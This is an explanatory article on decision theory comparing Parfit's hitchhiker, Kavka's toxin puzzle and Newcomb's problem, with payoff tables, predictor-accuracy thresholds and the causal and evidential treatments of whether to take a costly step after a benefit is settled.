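# Parfit's hitchhiker, the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem: is it rational to pay a cost once the benefit is settled?

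## What happens in the hitchhiker, toxin and Newcomb problems?

Parfit's hitchhiker, the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem are thought experiments about rational choice. They are discussed in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, and in the philosophy of action, which studies intentions and reasons. In each one, a person gains a large benefit if another party can tell in advance that they will later make a small sacrifice. The hitchhiker has to pay a driver, the person in the toxin puzzle has to drink a mild poison, and the person in Newcomb's problem has to leave $1,000 behind. The other party decides first, so whether the person gets the benefit is settled before they can act, and the act cannot change it.

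The *costly step* is the later act, which leaves the agent worse off and can no longer affect the benefit. To *follow through* is to take the costly step. The *detector* settles the benefit by reading the agent's intention or predicting the agent's act. It is the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a brain scanner in the toxin puzzle and the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The original hitchhiker case comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He manages to stop the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay until they get there, so he can only promise the reward.

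The hitchhiker is "transparent", meaning he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him than keeping the money. He therefore knows that he would break the promise, and because the stranger can see that he knows it, he spends the night in the desert.

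In this version, nobody dies and the amount of the reward isn't specified. The main character is, strictly speaking, a motorist with a broken car rather than a hitchhiker.

Parfit used the case to make a point about *dispositions*, which are standing tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The motorist is disposed to be never self-denying, meaning that he never does what is worse for him, while a trustworthy person is disposed to keep promises even at a loss. At every point the motorist does the best thing for himself that he can, yet his disposition leaves him worse off than a trustworthy person would be. The Self-interest Theory holds that each person's supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. Parfit calls the theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" for a person when being never self-denying makes that person's life go worse than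 some other disposition would.

Parfit argues that the motorist cannot simply decide, in the desert, to keep his word. The motorist knows that paying will be worse for him after the ride, and that he never does what he knows will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. Nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. To decide to pay, he would have to believe that he was going to stop being never self-denying, and then he would be a different sort of person from the one in the story.

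Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a harsher version in a later post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, and the Alignment Forum's entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* reproduces his wording. In this version, the traveller is running out of water and close to death. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is very good at reading tiny involuntary facial movements. Both he and the traveller are perfectly selfish. He will drive to town if he benefits from it, and he asks whether the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. The traveller realises there will be no motive to pay once they are in town but says yes anyway, and the driver leaves without the traveller.

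Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the fare at $1,000 and makes the driver harder to satisfy. He does not want to deal with a small claims court, so he won't accept a contract in place of an honest answer. He may also ask whether the traveller has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another in the city, and he watches the traveller's face during each answer.

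The driver asks whether the traveller will pay, reads the traveller's face, and then either gives the lift or drives off. The traveller reaches the cash machine in town only after getting the lift. A payoff table can value a free rescue at $0, a rescue with the $1,000 fare paid at −$1,000, and death at −$1,000,000, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020).

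| | Driver expects payment and gives the lift | Driver expects refusal and drives off |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller would pay in town | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Traveller would refuse in town | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

The two outcomes on the right are equal because a traveller left in the desert never gets to pay or refuse. If the driver reads faces perfectly, only the top-left and bottom-right outcomes are possible. Arbital's entry points out that the problem still arises if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided the traveller values the change in the odds of survival at more than $1,000. If the traveller values life at $1,000,000, a change of a little over a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

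### The toxin puzzle

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants the money, and reads the traveller's mind only to find out whether the traveller will pay. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which the person offering the reward does not care about the later act at all. An eccentric billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 for intending to drink a vial of toxin, which would make the drinker painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He stresses that actually drinking it is not part of the bargain.

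The clock matters here, so it is worth setting out:

- During the evening the agent signs the agreement.
- At midnight a brain scanner checks whether she intends to drink the toxin the following afternoon. She has no doubt that it will give the right answer.
- By 10 a.m. the million is in her bank account or it isn't, and she can look.
- In the afternoon she drinks or leaves the vial alone. She is free to change her mind after the money arrives, and keeping it does not depend on what she does.

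An *intention* here is a settled commitment to do something later, as opposed to a wish or a mere prediction that one will do it. An agent who repeats "I will drink that toxin" at 11.59 p.m. while planning to pour it away after breakfast does not intend to drink it, so the scanner will not detect an intention. Kavka also treats intentions as dispositions to act that are based on the agent's reasons for acting, and he uses this to explain why the intention to drink the toxin is so hard to form.

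| | Scanner finds the intention at midnight | Scanner finds no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drinks in the afternoon | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | A day's illness |
| Agent does not drink | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

The contract in the toxin puzzle rules out the obvious solution, *precommitment*, which means arranging in advance to remove the later choice or change its payoffs. In Kavka's story, the agent's son, who plans strategy for the Pentagon, suggests several such arrangements. She could promise to drink, to someone who would never release her from the promise. She could sign away all her assets, including the winnings, to the political party she likes least if the toxin is still in the vial by evening. She could hire a hitman to kill her unless she drinks. Any of these would make drinking the sensible thing to do in the afternoon, so she could easily intend to do it and there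 would be no puzzle. The contract also rules out hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and arranging to forget the relevant facts.

Kavka concedes that a promise to oneself could help an agent who takes pride in never letting herself off such a promise, but he stipulates that the agent in his puzzle is not like this.

Kavka also rules out statistical evidence that would link drinking to winning. As midnight approaches, the agent hopes to find that earlier recipients of the offer won the money when and only when they went on to drink, so that she could see drinking as a condition of winning. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has had the offer before. In Kavka's alternative ending, people have, and the winners drank less often than the losers. She has no track record to rely on in either version. This matters for any comparison with Newcomb's problem, where the agent's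 confidence rests entirely on the track record.

The toxin puzzle grew out of a conversation between Kavka and the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's earlier paper on nuclear deterrence. This is why the story includes a relative at the Pentagon.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the oldest of the three cases, Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick, later a philosopher at Harvard, heard it from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, at what Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which made it famous.

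Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's own restatement of the problem. A Being can predict people's choices. It has already predicted many correctly, including those of other people in this situation, and the agent has enormous confidence in it. Nozick suggests picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. There are two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second.

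Before the agent chooses, the Being puts the million in the second box if it predicts that she will take only that box. It leaves the box empty if it predicts that she will take both boxes or let some random event decide for her. She knows all these rules, and the Being knows that she knows them.

Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original version. Most versions now let the agent see the $1,000, which makes no substantive difference. Nozick wrote of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but Schmidtz and Wright make the predictor right 90 per cent of the time, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make it 99 per cent. Taking only the second box is called "one-boxing" and taking both is called "two-boxing". The costly step is leaving the $1,000 behind.

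| | Prediction: one box, so the second box holds $1,000,000 | Prediction: both boxes, so the second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the $1,000 behind | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The bottom row is $1,000 better than the top in both columns. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world that the choice cannot affect, so taking both boxes dominates leaving the $1,000 behind.

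The last clause of that definition matters because the same problem also fits a table in which neither choice is better in every column. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", taking both boxes yields $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while leaving the $1,000 behind yields $1,000,000 and $0. But once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice helps to determine whether it was right, so these columns are states that her choice can affect. By contrast, her choice does not appear to affect whether there is money in the box.

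Nozick had considered a stricter condition, under which dominance counts only if the agent's choice is no evidence about which state she is in. He gave it up because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a hereditary disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also inclines people to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that would be evidence that the healthier man was his father. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice is evidence about who the father was, but it cannot affect who he was. Nozick concluded that a mere correlation between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside. He did not think the parallel settled Newcomb's problem by itself, and he warned that whatever makes one case clear and another unclear might also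 be a reason to decide them differently.

Readers of the magazine found the problem clear. Of the first 148 who wrote in to resolve the paradox after an earlier column of Gardner's, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation was possible. Because these readers chose to write in, the ratio is no guide to general opinion, but it shows how readily confident people reach opposite answers.

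### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A physicist who wrote to Gardner wondered whether the money is definitely in the box or definitely absent before anyone opens it. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the second box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. Nozick saw no significant difference between this problem and the original. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the agent can also look inside before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, who wrote about it in 2006.

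The agent's choice may now depend on what she sees, so the rule for filling the box must be stated more carefully. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts in the million if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only that box upon seeing the million there. The agent then looks in the box and chooses.

| | Agent sees $1,000,000 in the second box | Agent sees that the second box is empty |
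|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the $1,000 behind | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as before, but the agent now sees whether the million is there before she chooses. If the predictor is reliable, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million will instead find an empty box, because the predictor forecast what she would do in a situation that never arose.

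### Two ways of judging an act

Most of the argument over these cases involves two general theories of choice. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what she can expect it to cause. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT asks what leaving the $1,000 behind would cause. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by the value of the outcomes it is evidence for. A follower of EDT asks how good it would be to learn that she had left the $1,000 behind.

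The difference is easiest to see in the probabilities. Schmidtz and Wright set out the scheme of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which is the usual basis for EDT. For each act, take the payoff in each possible state, multiply it by the probability of that state *given that the agent does the act*, and add up the results:

value of act A = sum over states S of P(S given A) × payoff of A in S

A follower of CDT uses the same payoffs as a follower of evidential decision theory but weights them differently. When the act has no influence on the state, she uses the unconditional probability P(S), which is the same for every act, even if act and state are strongly correlated. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential weight on "the second box is full" is high if the agent leaves the $1,000 and low if she takes both boxes, while the causal weight is the same in either case.

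Each theory has serious defenders. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) cites Jeffrey and Arif Ahmed for evidential decision theory, and formulations by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and James Joyce for causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both theories in favour of their own.

In each case, the agent must decide, after the benefit is settled, whether to take a step that can now only leave her worse off. In the hitchhiker problem, the traveller is safely in town and can withdraw the cash to pay the waiting driver. In the toxin puzzle, the million is in the bank and the agent has yet to drink the toxin. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has gone and the contents of the second box are fixed, whether or not the agent can see them. Yet an agent who would refuse the step was unlikely to get the benefit in the first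 place.

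## What do the three problems have in common, and where do they differ?

Parfit's hitchhiker, the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem fit one schema with three times:

1. The agent has an intention or disposition concerning the costly step.
2. The detector reads it, or predicts the act, and grants or withholds a benefit worth B.
3. The agent takes the costly step, at a cost of c, or doesn't. The cost is much smaller than the benefit.

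There are four possible outcomes, listed here from best to worst for the agent.

| Outcome | Value | Parfit's hitchhiker | Toxin puzzle | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit without cost | B | Rescue, no fare | $1,000,000, no illness | $1,001,000 |
| Benefit with cost | B − c | Rescue, then the fare | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| Neither | 0 | Left in the desert | No money, no illness | $1,000 |
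| Cost without benefit | −c | Cannot happen | A day's illness for nothing | $0 |

In Newcomb's problem the values count from the $1,000 that anyone can have by taking both boxes.

By the third time, the detector has already determined whether the agent is choosing between the first two rows or between the last two, and skipping the costly step is better either way. Goldstein and Cave (2008), in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination and Newcomb's Puzzle*, call the top outcome the "jackpot", a useful name for all three cases.

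*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) compares Parfit's case with two others that share its structure. In one, which David Gauthier adapted from Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times, and both would do better by harvesting together. But once the first farmer's crop is in, helping with the second would take effort and gain him nothing. His neighbour can see this, and leaves him to harvest alone. In the other, by John Broome, a shepherd meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf lunges, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, and half the flock will die of fright or fall off a cliff. Both would prefer that the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then hand over his juiciest lamb. But the shepherd will have no reason to hand it over once the flock is safe, and the wolf can read his intentions.

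### How accurate must the detector be?

Suppose the detector judges each agent correctly with probability p, whether or not the agent is the sort who follows through. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow through leave the $1,000 behind whatever the second box holds. They always pay c, and they get B when the predictor is right, so their average is pB − c. People who take both boxes never pay c and get B only when the predictor is wrong, so their average is (1 − p)B. Those who follow through do better when

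pB − c > (1 − p)B, that is, when p > 1/2 + c/2B.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, people who take one box average more than people who take both if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, the figure Greene gives, which is barely better than chance. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

In the hitchhiker case, only the rescued pay. Travellers who would pay get a lift with probability p, so they average p(B − c), while those who would refuse average (1 − p)B as before. The payers do better when

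p(B − c) > (1 − p)B, that is, when p > B/(2B − c).

For the same sums this is about 0.50025, slightly lower than in Newcomb's problem because an honest traveller whom the driver misjudges does not also lose the fare. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Compared with being left in the desert, payers then gain $989,010 on average and refusers gain $10,000.

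With transparent boxes, the threshold depends on what the agent does when she finds the second box empty. If she then takes the $1,000, she pays c only when she has received B, and the hitchhiker formula applies. If she leaves the $1,000 even then, the Newcomb formula applies.

Using the same p for both kinds of agent is a simplification. Let q be the chance that someone who follows through gets the benefit, and r the chance that someone who refuses gets it. In Newcomb's problem, those who follow through do better when (q − r)B > c, which means q must exceed r by more than c/B, or a tenth of a percentage point for the usual sums. A driver who gave everyone a lift would be right about every honest traveller, but q and r would be equal, so the refusers would do better.

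The thresholds also depend on valuing every dollar equally. Greene notes, citing David Lewis, that the predictor must be right more than 68 per cent of the time if the utility of x dollars is ln(1 + x), though the formula gives a slightly lower threshold of about two thirds. The threshold rises because $1,000 has about half the utility of $1,000,000 on this scale, so a person with nothing else gives up a lot by leaving it behind. Greene still thinks that such problems are common in ordinary life. He suggests getting tenure, getting married and being granted parole as cases where people receive large benefits because others predict their later behaviour, probably at least slightly better than chance.

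Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, does a similar calculation for an imperfect scanner, using a lie detector with separate accuracy rates for lies and true statements. If both rates equal p, people who intend to drink average pB − c and people who don't average (1 − p)B, which gives the Newcomb threshold again. In his example, Wapner sets the cost of a day's illness at $100,000 and assumes the detector recognises 80 per cent of lies and 90 per cent of true statements. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect $800,000, while someone who falsely claims to intend it can expect $200,000.

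However, Wapner's formula subtracts the toxin's harm from the payoff of everyone who intends to drink, as if they all went on to drink it. An agent who at midnight intended to drink, but later didn't, would average pB, more than either group in his calculation. Wapner rejects the advice to form the intention because he thinks a rational person who understands the puzzle cannot do so.

All these figures compare kinds of agent rather than acts, so the thresholds don't settle what the traveller should do at the cash machine. She has already had her lift, and paying takes her from B to B − c whether the driver is right 51 per cent of the time or 99. Someone who thinks she should keep the money can accept the arithmetic and say that the payers did better because the driver picked them. The case for paying needs a further argument for judging her act by how people like her tend to fare.

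### Where the cases come apart

The schema leaves out four details that could bear on whether the agent should follow through.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Toxin puzzle | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector goes by | Sincerity now, as a sign of payment later | Intention at midnight | Predicted act | Predicted act on seeing a full box |
| Does the agent know the result when she acts? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
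| Can she win the jackpot against a perfect detector? | Depends on what the driver detects | Yes | No | No |
| Does she owe anyone the costly step? | Arguably the driver | No | No | No |

Parfit's driver can tell whether the traveller is lying, Gauthier's farmer knows his neighbour's disposition, and Broome's wolf knows the shepherd's intentions. Greene argues that this knowledge matters only as a guide to what the person will do. If the driver sees that the traveller sincerely believes he will pay, but expects him to change his mind on the way to town, his sincerity is no use to her. If she sees that he believes he will refuse, but expects him to change his mind, she might rescue him anyway. Greene concludes that the driver, the farmer and the wolf must be able to predict acts reliably, and he classes all three cases as Newcomb problems in which the agent already knows the prediction.

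That is plausible for a driver who wants her money. But detecting lies is different from predicting payment. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce a driver who is good at detecting lies, then have her predict whether the traveller will pay when they compare the case with transparent boxes. The two descriptions match only because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that travellers know what they would do in town. Without that assumption, a traveller could sincerely expect to pay, decide not to at the cash machine, and get a free ride from a driver who had correctly judged that the traveller wasn't lying.

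In Newcomb's problem the agent may not have an intention for the predictor to read. Greene quotes a version by James Joyce in which a rich psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her $1,000. He tells her that the previous Friday he put $1,000,000 in her account if he predicted that she would refuse the offer. She hadn't heard of the offer on Friday, so she had at most a disposition to refuse it. The traveller in the desert and the agent in the toxin puzzle hear the terms before their intentions are judged, so they can at least try to change their state of mind.

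The toxin puzzle is the only one of the three in which the intention matters for its own sake. In Kavka's case, the intention to drink is perfectly correlated with winning the prize, but the nephew's inquiries leave the agent with no evidence that drinking itself is correlated with winning. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor's record directly links taking one box to getting the million.

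To apply the Newcomb formula to the toxin puzzle, we also need to know what share of the people who intend at midnight to drink the toxin actually drink it the following afternoon. Wapner in effect sets this share at 100 per cent. Kavka's story does not give the figure, and even a perfect scanner of intentions would not reveal it.

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines its subject as cases where a choice correlates with the outcome through something other than the act's direct physical consequences. Its list includes the hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem but not the toxin puzzle. The toxin puzzle would fit the definition only if drinking the toxin correlated with winning the money.

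The original Newcomb problem is the only one of the three in which the agent acts without knowing whether she has the benefit. This matters for evidential decision theory, because a choice cannot be good news about the contents of a box if the agent already knows them.

It also makes the problem harder to state. Suppose the predictor fills a transparent box if and only if he predicts that the agent will take one box, and she has decided to take one box if and only if the million isn't there. If he fills the box, she takes both, and if he leaves it empty, she takes one, so he is wrong either way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* avoids this by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which covers every observation she might make, rather than the decision itself. The predictor can then ask what she would do if she saw a full box. The hitchhiker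 case doesn't have this problem, because the driver is only asking what the traveller would do after reaching town.

If Newcomb's predictor is infallible, nobody ever gets $1,001,000. The only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. In the toxin puzzle, the agent can win the prize without drinking even if the scanner is infallible, because she may intend at midnight to drink the toxin and then change her mind in the morning. The scanner would still have been right about her intention at midnight. Planning to change her mind would prevent her from having that intention, but the rules allow an unplanned change.

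Greene uses this to argue that the toxin puzzle is no special threat to the ordinary view that an agent should choose whatever is best at the time of choice. On that view, the agent should get the intention before midnight, if possible, and drop it afterwards. Greene thinks this is correct and that people who do so are as likely as anyone else to win. He contrasts the puzzle with a "newcombized" version, in which the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that the agent will drink. In that version, someone who would not drink can expect to miss out on the million. Greene's argument assumes that a person who will drop the intention after midnight can still form it before midnight, which Kavka doubts.

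The two versions also differ over precommitment. In the newcombized version, an agent who guarantees that she will drink also guarantees that she will get the prize. Greene, following Edward McClennen, notes that in Kavka's version, guaranteeing that she will drink doesn't guarantee that she intends to. This objection is strongest against arrangements that remove the choice and weakest against those, like the hired killer, that only change its consequences.

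A traveller who refuses to pay cheats the driver who saved her life, whereas someone who takes both boxes cheats nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this as one reason why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They also suggest that the vivid image is death in the desert in one story and the money left in the box in the other. They regard both differences as effects of how the problems are presented, and conclude that intuitions about such cases deserve little trust. But a debt to a rescuer is a good reason to pay. If the traveller cares about that debt, paying is not simply a cost to her, and the case no longer fits the schema.

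For this reason Greene specifies that the traveller cares only about getting home and spending as little as possible. But the problem can also arise for unselfish people. Greene describes a Newcomb problem for a utilitarian, in which the predictor offers to give $1,000 to an effective charity and has already given it $1,000,000 if he predicted she would turn the offer down. She wants the charity to get as much money as possible, so she faces the same choice as before. Broome's shepherd is also a useful check, since few people would say he owes the wolf a lamb.

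### Goldstein and Cave's unified account

Goldstein and Cave think the differences between the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem are superficial. Goldstein had already argued in *Examining boxing and toxin* (2003) that people in the two puzzles suffer the same "state of torment". The Newcomb player wants to be a one-boxer by temperament and then, when choosing, to change without having planned to and take both boxes. The toxin player wants to keep the intention to drink while knowing she need not act on it to win.

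Goldstein and Cave trace this to a common form. In each case, the jackpot consists of having some attitude towards doing a thing and then not doing it. A person seeking the jackpot takes the same attitude towards that combination, and therefore towards each half of it. Someone who intends to win the toxin jackpot intends to drink and also intends not to drink. The Newcomb player wants to take one box, because the predictor rewards people who want to, and also wants to take both. Each person reasons her way to one option, sees that this favours the other, and goes back and forth without end.

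They find the same pattern in the surprise examination. A teacher announces a surprise examination for one day next week. A pupil reasons that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening he would expect it. Thursday is then the last possible day, so he rules it out the same way, and so on back to Monday. The jackpot is an examination on Friday that he is not justified in expecting, even though he is justified in believing the teacher who announced it.

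Goldstein and Cave acknowledge several differences between their three puzzles but call them insignificant. One is that the pupil wins only if the teacher is right, while the Newcomb player wins the jackpot only if the predictor is wrong. The toxin puzzle differs from Newcomb's problem in the same way, since its jackpot requires the scanner to detect a real intention. Goldstein and Cave reply that the billionaire could bet against the players, so that she too would lose whenever somebody won the jackpot. But the bet would only give her a stake in the result, and the scanner would still have read the player's intention correctly.

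Their account also applies only to people who insist on the jackpot. An agent who would be content with the second-best outcome, the benefit with the cost, can want to take one box and take it, or intend to drink the toxin and drink it, without any conflict in her attitudes. Goldstein and Cave accept this for Newcomb's problem, where they say a player who wants to maximise expected winnings should take one box. So they have found a real similarity in what it is like to try for the jackpot, but it doesn't help an agent who is ready to pay the cost and wonders, when the time comes, whether she has any reason to.

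Goldstein and Cave propose that the player stop reasoning and rely on chance. They call this "Pyrrhonian" after the ancient sceptics, who suspended judgement when arguments on both sides seemed equally strong. In Newcomb's problem, the player tosses a coin and takes both boxes on heads and one box on tails. She must be fully prepared to obey the coin, because the predictor can spot anyone who plans to ignore tails. The predictor then can't do better than guess at random, so the player has a one in four chance of the jackpot. They estimate that otherwise, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, only about one player in 200 wins it.

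The player also has a one in four chance of getting nothing. In Goldstein and Cave's version, where the first box holds $10,000, the four equally likely results average $505,000, while people who simply take one box average $990,000. So flipping the coin is a good plan only for someone who cares much more about the jackpot than about money. It fails completely under Nozick's original rules, because the predictor leaves the second box empty for anyone who decides at random.

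A coin can't make someone intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it. Goldstein and Cave suggest flipping it to choose where to drink instead, with a dark, crowded nightclub as one option. The player sincerely intends to drink, but somebody may jostle her and spill the toxin. They admit that training a cat to trip her wouldn't work, because her intention would then be "at best half-baked". Choosing a venue because it makes spillage likely seems open to the same complaint. If the toxin does spill, the player has won by accident, without deciding whether to drink it.

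### Intentions with effects of their own

Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, explain more precisely what is odd about the toxin puzzle. They argue that in standard decision theory, an ideal agent's intentions are just her plan of action, and the plan matters only through the acts it leads to. But some intentions have what they call "autonomous" consequences, which arise when two plans would lead to exactly the same acts and events yet have different payoffs.

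Van Hees and Roy illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. One bomber attacks a school to kill the children and terrorise the population. Another attacks a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Both kill the children, but only the first intends to, and he may be more likely to be prosecuted for war crimes. Their plans differ in that only the second would still have dropped his bombs if the school had been empty.

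Wapner borrows a gentler example from Hoefer and colleagues. A golfer's follow-through can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but intending to follow through helps her line up and swing properly beforehand. Apparently, though, she can't get the swing right without completing it, whereas an agent in the toxin puzzle is free not to drink after forming the intention.

To model the toxin puzzle, van Hees and Roy treat forming the intention as a move in its own right. The agent first forms the intention to drink or doesn't. If she does, she gets the million and then chooses whether to drink. They assume that nobody offers her the toxin if she hasn't formed the intention, so drinking for nothing drops out, as it does in the hitchhiker case. They then impose two requirements of rationality:

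- The agent does not intend a plan when a plan with a higher expected payoff is available.
- If she intends to form the intention to do something, she also intends to do it.

No plan satisfies both requirements. The most profitable plan is to form the intention and then not drink, but this breaks the second. Forming the intention and then drinking satisfies the second but breaks the first, because it makes her ill for a day when she could avoid it. Never forming the intention also breaks the first, because she doesn't get the million.

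Van Hees and Roy prove that this conflict extends beyond the toxin puzzle. In any decision problem where an agent can form the intention to do one thing and will later be able to do another instead, some assignment of payoffs makes their requirements impossible to satisfy together. Their proof uses payoffs that reward the agent only if she forms the intention and then does the other thing. It doesn't show how often the conflict arises, and it assumes ideal agents with full information, so nobody changes her mind because of an unforeseen event.

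The same analysis fits a driver who reads only what the traveller intends in the desert. It doesn't fit a Newcomb predictor who goes by the later act, because the agent gains nothing by forming an intention she won't carry out. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, nevertheless says the puzzles are similar in an important way, since both show how someone can have a reason to intend an act without a reason to do it. That holds for Newcomb's problem if the agent can form an intention before the prediction and the predictor relies on it. In Joyce's version, she hears of the offer too late to form that intention before the prediction.

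Van Hees and Roy describe the toxin puzzle as a "one person reciprocation problem", since the agent at midnight needs something from herself in the afternoon, much as Hume's farmers need something from each other. Greene gives an everyday example of this kind from his own exercise routine, in which he is both predictor and agent. When he can't face his usual four laps of the park, he makes a deal with himself to run only three. But he can predict that after three laps a fourth will seem best and that he will probably run it, so the deal no longer motivates him and he stays at home.

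## Why do the standard theories advise against the costly step?

The argument against the costly step has three premises:

1. The detector has already granted or withheld the benefit, and nothing the agent can do now will change that.
2. Whichever the detector did, the agent ends up worse off if she takes the costly step than if she doesn't.
3. A rational agent never chooses an option that is worse than another in every state of the world her choice cannot affect.

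It follows that a rational agent does not take the costly step.

In Newcomb's problem, leaving the $1,000 behind makes the agent $1,000 poorer whether the second box is full or empty. The loss is the same if the boxes are transparent and she can see which it is. In the toxin puzzle, drinking adds a day's illness whether or not the million has arrived, so the agent can decide not to drink without knowing whether she has been paid. The hitchhiker has only one state to consider, because she is already in town when she chooses between losing $1,000 and losing nothing.

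The third premise therefore matters mainly in the original Newcomb problem. Someone who rejects it could still refuse to pay the driver, because preferring to keep $1,000 doesn't require a principle about unknown states.

A few philosophers instead dispute the first premise, which most of the literature takes for granted. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a collection of essays, describes an argument by Huw Price and Yang Liu that the agent should regard taking one box as causing the earlier prediction. They think that facts about causation rest on facts about what it is rational to do, so if taking one box is a good way to get the million, it counts as a cause of the million. Wolfgang Spohn also defends one-boxing on causal grounds, but with a different argument.

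### The causal calculation

Let q now be the agent's probability that the million is in the second box. A follower of causal decision theory uses the same q for both options:

leaving the $1,000 behind = q × $1,000,000

taking both boxes = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected value of taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever q is. If she is 90 per cent sure of the million, she expects $901,000 from both boxes and $900,000 from one. If she is 10 per cent sure, she expects $101,000 and $100,000. The predictor's accuracy affects how much she expects to take home but not which option she prefers.

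Her value for q will probably fall while she deliberates, because as she comes to think that she will take both boxes, she also comes to think that the second one is empty. This is disappointing, but it gives her no reason to change her mind, because the gap is still $1,000. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow bases a principle called "Minimal CDT" on this kind of stability. When an agent has two options and one would have the higher causal utility whichever she chose, the principle requires her to choose that one. Gallow rejects orthodox CDT but accepts this part of it.

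Some decisions are not stable in this way. In an example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already written down the city where he expects to find the man. Any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to stay in Damascus, and vice versa. Critics of CDT emphasize such cases, but none of our three problems is one of them.

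Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, start from the idea that a person making a major decision should ask what *would* happen if she did each of the available acts. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), uses the grammar of conditionals to explain the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxers are persuaded by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are persuaded that if they left the $1,000, they *would* end up $1,000 worse off than they will be with both boxes. These conditionals are consistent, so someone who accepts both still needs to know which should guide her choice.

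### Why followers of EDT take one box but keep the fare

A follower of evidential decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind if the predictor is reliable enough. She assigns different probabilities to the contents of the box under the two options only because her choice is evidence about what the box contains.

In town, the traveller has no such evidence left to gain. She is certain of her rescue, so its probability is 1 given either choice. Paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing $0, the same figures that CDT gives. For the same reason, a follower of EDT who can see into both of Newcomb's boxes takes both, whether or not she sees the million.

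The standard theories also advise against drinking the toxin once the agent has looked at her bank balance. If she hasn't looked, she could in principle treat drinking as evidence that the midnight scan detected an intention to drink. But she presumably remembers what she intended at midnight, so drinking can give her little new evidence about the scan.

| Choice | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
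|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver, once in town | Refuses | Refuses |
| Drink the toxin, once the bank has opened | Refuses | Refuses |
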